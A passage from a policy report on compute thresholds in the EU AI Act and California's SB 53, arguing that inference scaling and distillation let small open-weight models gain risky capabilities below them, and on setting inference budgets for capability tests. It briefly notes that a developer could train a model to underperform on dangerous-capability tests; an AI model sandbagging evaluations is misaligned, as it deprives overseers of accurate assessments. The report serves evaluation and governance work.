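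The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary duties, but not from these. A developer can argue that its model isn't among the most capable even though it crosses the threshold.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. According to Ord, it combines this with a revenue threshold to determine which companies must meet its transparency requirements.

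Small models are far below both thresholds. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. A dense model with 27 billion parameters would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations only after training on about 62 trillion tokens. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach it after about 16 trillion, so the largest open-weight models are probably above it.

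OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was probably below the threshold. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about 7.5 × 10^24 operations even if the chips ran at their full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The threshold alone would therefore probably not have required the hostile fine-tuning tests that OpenAI ran before release.

### Which computation counts

The Act counts computation that improves a model before deployment. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include inference used to make private training data. If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude computation used for safety tests, publicly available synthetic data, training reward models and training any larger teacher model used in distillation.

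The count excludes inference by users after release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, explicitly excludes methods such as repeated sampling and search when someone other than the developer applies them. The study gives its authors' views rather than the Commission's, but the wording of the Act supports the same reading.

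These rules favor distilled models, because a small model can benefit from a frontier model's training while its own compute total stays low. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of private reasoning for a small model to learn from. That takes about 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the EU threshold, and the much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher doesn't count.

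The guidelines apply similar reasoning to people who modify a model. Modifiers take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The $36 of computation that improved a 32-billion-parameter model at security puzzles would be far below that threshold.

### How far inference can move a model

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference. The example relies on an estimate that increasing inference tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing pre-training by a factor of 3 to 10. At those rates, 10,000 times more inference is equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times more training, a range that includes Ord's figure of 1,000.

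By the same estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations would need between 10 and about 125 times more inference to match one trained with 10^25, the EU's threshold, while staying legally below it. Ruiloba Portilla's figures for graduate-level science questions give a ratio of about 14, near the lower end of that range.

Many attackers could afford such an increase for a few tasks. But Ord notes that the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few powers of ten, and that getting past that point takes substantial research and engineering. The smaller model should also need a much larger increase on long tasks without intermediate checks, where the budget multiplier can grow into the thousands.

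Regulators can't solve the problem just by adding inference to the total, because a developer can estimate training computation before training begins but can't know how much computation a future user will use on one task.

### Why keep a training threshold

Erben and colleagues defend the threshold as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, ideally the 10 to 20 most advanced, and not as a measure of how dangerous each one is. Training computation suits that purpose because outsiders can check it without seeing a company's secrets, and a threshold based on it mostly spares developers with little money.

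Ord also thinks regulators should not necessarily abandon these thresholds. Heavily trained models also benefit from inference, so the most capable models are still likely to be the ones that used the most computation. The results for open-weight models fit this view, since those that completed long simulated attacks were among the largest.

The threshold still needs adjusting. Better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it, but regulators can examine only so many models, which is a reason to raise it. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reports that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, whereas hundreds of models may pass 10^25 within a few years. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year.

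Raising the threshold would keep attention on the frontier but leave even more capable models below it. Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power of designation to deal with those models. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, and both affect how much it can do with a large budget.

However, designation requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and a small model might become dangerous while still well behind them. If the most advanced models improve, a small model that matches last year's dangerous models may not qualify on capability, although the Commission could still cite its impact.

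Ord suggests a second threshold, perhaps at 10^24 operations, for models whose later training lets them make good use of heavy inference. A dense 27-billion-parameter model would cross it after about 6 trillion training tokens, so this rule could cover models that run on a single consumer graphics card. It would also apply to many more developers and, as Ord acknowledges, make a simple rule less clear. Another option is to classify models by testing what they can do with a large inference budget. Ord says the EU's Act allows this but SB 53 does not.

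### Harm from models far below the threshold

In July 2024, before reasoning models appeared, Kembery argued in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that rules based on large amounts of computation would miss small, open-weight and augmented models.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) supports that argument with data on more than 5,000 open models. Puri, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks and tracked how large a model had to be to pass a given average. The size needed to pass 35% fell about tenfold in a year. That was a middling score, since the highest average on the leaderboard was 52%. Puri consulted many of the study's web sources in May 2025, which suggests that the year ended around then.

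Puri then estimated the computation needed for harmful campaigns, including disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes. Puri started from real cases, such as a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit, and divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio. Puri measured the computation needed to generate these on an Nvidia V100 chip and varied the assumptions. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, which Puri says would cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

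The simulations assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They measured whether an attacker had the resources to generate the material, but not whether the material would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry out the campaigns, but expects that they will be able to soon if they can't already. There is some evidence that they can carry out parts of the campaigns. In one study Puri cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

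The study provides little evidence about inference scaling in particular. Puri names it as one cause of the spread of capabilities to small models, alongside compressed parameters, agent software and better tools, but does not separate their effects. Many of the campaigns also need a large volume of output more than long reasoning. The Brexit campaign involved roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 100 tokens each, 100,000 posts would take 10 million tokens, a tenth of the budget for a single attempt at AISI's simulated network attack.

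Lower compute limits would not be a practical remedy, because a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop ordinary work. Puri found that such work, including predicting protein structures and training a spam filter, takes more computation than any of the campaigns. Puri recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities instead, but warns that such tests go out of date quickly and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them.

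### Who chooses the test budget

Capability tests avoid the problem with training thresholds only if they allow enough inference. Ord reports that the EU's Code of Practice for complying with the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference computation into account. The developer still decides how much inference is enough.

Martino Lena objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) that developers don't have to disclose such decisions, including when they stopped testing. The Commission has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations since August 2, 2026, but no official European standard sets a common budget. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

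Safety tests vary considerably in how much inference they allow. OpenAI gave gpt-oss up to 12 attempts at each security challenge, while AISI's 2026 cyber tests set limits of 2.5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI published its results for GLM-5.2 in July, a month after the model's release. Defenders could still use the results, but they came too late to inform the decision to publish the weights.

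### Four ways to allow for larger budgets

Evaluators can keep raising the budget until the gains level off, as METR did in its study of software tasks. This works well when a model succeeds often enough to produce a clear curve, but it can fail badly when success is rare. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt on each of ten tasks. With ten attempts per task, there is a 90% chance that the evaluator sees no success at all and could wrongly conclude that the gains have leveled off. With 1,000 attempts per task, the model would solve about 63% of the tasks.

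McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of results against budget, which lets readers pick the budget that matches the attacker they have in mind. This adds little cost because evaluators can replay long runs under lower limits, as Kassianik and colleagues did with dollar caps. But a curve doesn't determine which budget should count in a release decision, and it stops at the largest budget the evaluator paid for.

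Extrapolation can extend the curve with little extra compute, but it is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success on its first attempt, and OpenAI's formula for repeated attempts is used to predict the rest. If α, which measures how independent the attempts are, is 0.30, the model solves 37.5% of challenges within 12 attempts and needs about 440 attempts to solve 75%. If α is 0.25, it solves 34.0% within 12 but needs about 1,490 to reach 75%. In a test with 100 challenges, the difference between 37.5% and 34.0% could easily be chance, yet it more than triples the estimated number of attempts needed to reach 75%. Evaluators could check the formula with a few very long runs on selected tasks.

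The fourth remedy is to repeat the tests as prices fall. For a fixed set of weights, the savings come from better chips and software. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that computation gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year, which would make an attacker's budget go about 2.5 times further in three years. More efficient software would add to that. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, or 125- to 1,000-fold over three years, but much of that fall comes from newer models, which don't make an old one cheaper to run.

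Retesting can also reveal improvements unrelated to price, such as a better harness or a new way to fine-tune the model. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on a set of games by changing two settings. Testing the same weights a year later could therefore give a much higher result at the same budget.

### Weights that nobody can recall

If a retest finds a danger in a closed model, the developer can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. The European Commission can require a company to recall a model from the market, but a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

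The test before an open release therefore has to allow for what attackers could afford later. If a determined attacker would spend $1,000 on one task today, the evaluator should spend about $2,500 per task to match what that $1,000 could buy in three years, based on falling chip prices alone. Better software and agent designs call for a larger margin. Even at $10,000 per task, testing ten tasks would cost $100,000, a tenth of the $1 million attacker budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. A large developer can afford that, but a small one may not. For models below the threshold, the EU's systemic-risk rules don't require this testing unless the Commission designates the model.

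How far ahead to look depends on how long the model will remain one of the best an attacker can get. If a better open-weight model comes out within a year, most attackers will switch to it, and the old model's performance at much larger budgets will matter less. But a developer can't be sure of that when publishing the weights.

Developers can also leave time between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3. A longer interval would let outside evaluators test the model with large budgets and new harnesses while the developer could still keep the weights private.
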